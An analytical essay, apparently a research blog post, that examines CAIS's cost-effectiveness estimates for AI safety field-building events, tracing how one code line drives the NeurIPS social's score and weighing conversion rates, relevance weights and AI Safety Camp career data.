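Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, commented on LessWrong that the scores for the social and the workshop seemed to depend heavily on how many people the events "converted" to safety research. Filan could not find an explanation of those numbers. Oliver Zhang, who had given the project high-level guidance, replied with the arithmetic for the workshop's authors.

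Zhang started from about 107 papers with separate sets of authors, because the main practitioner CAIS interviewed about workshops found it easiest to think in terms of papers. Practitioners believed that without the workshop, about 3% of these papers would have a topic relevance of 100, 30% would have a relevance of 10, 30% a relevance of 1, and most of the rest a relevance of 0.1. Zhang gave the average as 3.41, but the listed percentages give about 6.3, so either one of them or the average is wrong. The error may not affect the score, which depends on the change in relevance and not on its starting level.

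Practitioners also estimated how many papers of each kind the workshop would produce and the probability that those papers would not have existed without it. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Relevance of topic | Expected papers | Chance the workshop caused them | Relevance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
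| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |

The total is 9.45, or about 0.09 for each of the 107 papers. A shift of that size in the authors' later research would fall within the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that CAIS reported for its events. More than half of the total comes from the top row, which represents a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper.

The 0.09 also depends on the assumption that these authors would otherwise have done work of almost no relevance. The table implies that the workshop caused about 2.1 papers. If their authors would otherwise have done work with the average relevance of 3.41, they gave up about 7 points of relevance to write these papers, and the gain falls to about 0.02.

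Filan replied that he still had no strong sense of where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them. He wrote that a procedure for turning intuitions into decisions might suit CAIS but was "not obviously incredibly useful for the rest of us". He added that he had not tried very hard to follow the spreadsheet and script. Zhang had already conceded much of this, calling the process far from perfect and saying that CAIS would want to survey participants before and after future events.

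Zhang argued in the model's defense that the ranking of the events depends little on these shifts. He said the assumed effects on relevance differ between programs by a factor of about 2, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and the average weight for type of researcher by a factor of about 7. Filan answered that this holds only if the effects are in fact similar. Changing all of them by the same proportion would not change the ranking, but a workshop that converted 100 times as many people as a social would.

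Filan is right about this. The factor of 2 came from the same interviews as everything else, so it can't independently support the ranking. The model estimates that the social was about nine times as cost-effective as the workshop. Workshop authors had spent weeks on a paper, while CAIS counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes as attending. The average author's later research could plausibly have changed nine times as much as the average guest's.

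### One line in the social's code

The reader who reran the code for *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* also questioned the figure for the social. Attendees' average relevance rose by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.2574, which produced about 0.5 QARYs per attendee. That is worth as much as 100 hours of an average scientist's work on trojans today, and the evening cost only about $17 per attendee. The reader found this surprising and wondered whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there.

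The rerun reproduced CAIS's figures for the social and came very close for the workshop. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, it gave 21 QARYs instead of 26, or 320 per $1 million instead of 390, perhaps because the model draws some quantities at random. At 320, the competition is 1.9 times as cost-effective as the scientist baseline, instead of 2.3 times.

The reader traced the social's gain to one expression:

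(0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100) / 400 = 0.0515

The second term seems to mean that, in expectation, 0.2 people switch to research with a relevance of 100. Zhang's workshop figures multiply a fractional number of expected papers by the relevance of their topic, and 100 is the weight CAIS gives to research on power aversion. The reader instead took the term to mean that 103 participants each had an increase of 0.2. Both readings give the same score, but in the reader's version a third of the guests change their work slightly, while in the other there is about a one-in-five chance that somebody changes field.

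The second term accounts for 97% of the gain. Without it, the social would score about 840 QARYs per $1 million instead of 29,000. It would still be more cost-effective than the scientist baseline and the competition, but much less so than the workshop.

The 400 looks like the number of attendees, but the simulation produces about 312 on average. If 20.6 is the total gain for the whole event, dividing it by 400 and then counting only 312 people loses 22% of the benefit. Correcting this apparent mistake would raise the score of the social, which already ranks first, to about 37,000.

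The model also appears to apply the same gain to every guest, whatever their job. In the model, a professor is then as likely to change research direction as a PhD student, but counts for far more. Professors carry at least 60% of the total weight at the social, so if none of them changed their research afterwards, the event would lose at least 60% of its estimated benefit.

### What moves researchers to a new topic

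Research on conferences supports the idea that meeting people matters. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, 2021) tracked interactions among hundreds of scientists at multi-day conferences in several fields over five years. Patterns of interaction predicted who went on to form new collaborations, even when the scientists had not chosen whom to meet. This strengthens the case that the meetings themselves had an effect, since people who choose whom to meet may pick those they would have worked with anyway. The NeurIPS social, however, was shorter and less structured, and guests largely chose their own company. Two people who already study robustness could also start working together without changing how relevant their research is.

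CAIS gave the online workshop a slightly larger average gain per participant than the in-person social. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) compares papers from before, during and after COVID-19 and finds that collaborations spread over greater distances while their scientific impact fell. CAIS's estimate could still be right, because some workshop participants had written papers and the social's guests had not. The study measures publications and citations, so it misses informal mentoring and the early development of ideas, which are much of what a social is supposed to offer.

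Changing topic also takes effort. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models the movement of scientists between areas in terms of how much they must learn. Movement is most efficient when those with the least to learn switch, and the learning required per person rises as less suitable people have to move too. CAIS's formula leaves out this learning and counts a researcher who moves to power aversion as fully productive there from the first day.

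Adding a learning period to the model would make only a modest difference. With a 20% discount, a lasting change loses 20% of its value if the first year is unproductive and 36% if the first two are. The need to learn a new topic matters more as a reason to doubt that people switch at all, especially to a topic far from their own. Entrants to the trojan competition had at least built a working detector or attack, but a guest at the social who became curious about power aversion would have had to start from scratch.

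The evidence on prizes is more favorable to CAIS. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) studied nearly all recognized scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after a prize, associated topics produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more new entrants than similar topics without one. Funding did not account for the growth. Topics grew more when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money, and the Trojan Detection Challenge had all three features.

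The comparison is limited because a recognized prize honors work that others already admire, while the competition paid people to attempt a set task. Prize committees may also be good at picking topics that are about to take off, and matching on past growth can't fully rule that out. Still, Jin and colleagues point to an effect that CAIS's model leaves out, since it credits the competition only with changes among its roughly 200 entrants. If one average scientist who never entered read about the results and moved permanently from an irrelevant topic to trojans, that switch alone would be worth about 45 QARYs, compared with the 26 that CAIS credited to the whole competition.

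None of these studies measures the probability CAIS needed, the chance that an event like these causes someone attending to move to safety research. CAIS recommended a comparison with a control group, which would be very hard for the social. If each social causes 0.2 people on average to move, about four socials in five would move nobody, and an evaluator would have to follow more than 15,000 guests at 50 socials to expect ten people to move because of them.

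The evaluator would also have to distinguish those ten from everyone who moved into safety for other reasons. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nine days before the workshop, and *Building the field of AI safety* attributes some of the field's later growth to the rise of advanced language models. Many people at NeurIPS that year probably became more interested in safety whether or not they went to a CAIS event.

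### The relevance weights

Even with better data on careers, the model would still depend on the weights of 1, 10 and 100 that it gives to different topics. CAIS presents these weights as its own judgment and calls them contentious. In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, CAIS explains the thousandfold spread between plausible views by noting that moving everyone from a relevance of 0 to 10 has the same value in the model as moving 1% of them from 0 to 1,000.

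A weight of 100 is a strong claim. It means CAIS would trade a year's work by 100 average scientists on adversarial robustness for a year's work by one average scientist on power aversion. One could accept this because hardly anybody was working on power aversion in 2022 and the problem bears directly on catastrophic risk. But one could also argue that the topic was too poorly defined for an average scientist to make progress on it, in which case the weight could be 10, or below 1.

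A change in this weight would affect the three events differently. Lowering it from 100 to 10 would cut the social's score from 29,000 to about 3,700, if the second term in the social's code means what it seems to mean. The part of the workshop's benefit that comes from its authors would fall by only about half, and the competition's score would stay at 390 because its topic already has a weight of 10. If the whole workshop estimate fell by half, the social's lead over the workshop would shrink from ninefold to about twofold. Zhang's defense of the ranking therefore depends on both CAIS's weights and similar shifts at each event.

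The weights also stay constant regardless of how many people already work on a topic. This fits poorly with CAIS's argument for the 20% discount, that early researchers matter more because their topic is more neglected. By that reasoning, the tenth researcher on power aversion should count for more than the thousandth. A single weight also can't reflect CAIS's expectation that research on power-seeking and deception would become more relevant once agents built on language models were established.

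### Counting researchers instead of research years

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks, offers a comparison based on actual careers. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 people from three of its online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed career toward safety.

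A survey gave less certain results. Four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal, but people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed course, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5% to 10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The report discloses that the camp's organizers paid $10,000 for the assessment and that two of the evaluating firm's directors were alumni of the camp. The assessment had no control group, and the camp attracts people who already want to work on safety.

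Even so, the camp's record allows a rough check on CAIS's guess. If a guest at the social was one hundredth as likely to change direction as a camp participant, about 310 guests would yield between 0.16 and 0.31 conversions, and CAIS's code seems to use 0.2. The guessed rate is therefore not absurd, but it is much less clear that the people who switched would include professors in proportion to their attendance, or that they would end up on topics worth 100.

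When a commenter pointed to CAIS's model, Holton tried converting the camp's results into QARYs. He assumed that each new researcher contributes 10 QARYs and costs $30,000, which gave 333 QARYs per $1 million. He called this similar to CAIS's estimate for ML Safety Scholars, its summer course for undergraduates, but that estimate was 19. Holton may have read the wrong row, since CAIS's estimate for undergraduate stipends was 340.

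Joel Becker objected that 333 was much too high. CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only about five years of present work. Holton accepted both points. He assumed that half of the new researchers became scientists, ignored the engineers, and cut ten years of work to 4.5:

333 × 0.45 / 2 ≈ 75

He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the 75 again, to about 37. These figures leave out CAIS's relevance weights. If the camp's graduates went into research with a relevance of 10, the 75 would become 750, and at 100 it would be 7,500. The camp could therefore rank below the scientist baseline or far above it, and the career data aren't enough to tell which.

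Ryan Kidd of MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers, objected to counting conversions for a different reason. MATS believes that much of its value comes from helping people become competent sooner, including people who would have entered the field anyway. Some researchers also go through several programs, so it is hard to say which one deserves the credit. Counting new researchers gives no value to speed, but counting QARYs does. At a 20% discount, starting a lasting career in safety one year earlier is worth a fifth as much as starting one that would never have happened. QARYs don't solve the problem of shared credit, since two programs could each claim the same person's later work in full.

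### The case for and against putting numbers on it

These exchanges are good evidence for the main argument for explicit models, that other people can find the mistakes. A stranger found the line that produces nearly all of the social's score and noticed that its divisor didn't match the simulated attendance. Becker cut Holton's estimate by more than three quarters in two sentences. If CAIS had written only that socials seemed like excellent value, Filan could have disagreed but would have had no specific number to ask about.

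Explicit models also let people rule out some explanations for a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether the social is more cost-effective than the workshop can see that the discount rate hardly affects the answer, and that they should argue about conversions and relevance instead.

The case against is that people are more likely to repeat a score than its assumptions. Holton said he had not read CAIS's work in full when he compared its result with his own, and he took away a figure nearly 18 times too high. The programs being scored also face a risk, since readers may remember a low score but not the caveat attached to it. CAIS published 4.7 QARYs per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship, the lowest figure of all, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that CAIS had not discussed the inputs with the fellowship's key organizers.

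Quantifying can also bias a comparison toward programs whose benefits are easiest to count. Holton said that, to be conservative, he treated effects as negligible in his assessment if he couldn't model or measure them well. This is cautious when judging a single program, but in a comparison it favors programs whose benefits show up in publication records over those that work through encouragement or mentoring. One camp alumnus, who co-founded the firm that carried out the assessment, said the camp's main value to him had been social encouragement and reduced uncertainty.

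People can trust a model more if its owner keeps replacing guesses with data. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has made only three commits, or saved sets of changes, to its public code repository, so there is little public sign that it is doing this. Some of CAIS's choices do fit the model's results. It ran two similar socials in 2023, and it replaced the low-scoring summer course with an introductory course that it expected to be more cost-effective. But these choices are weak evidence that the model guided CAIS, because it had already discontinued the summer course when it published the model, and it probably didn't need a 60-year integral to decide to repeat a $5,200 social.
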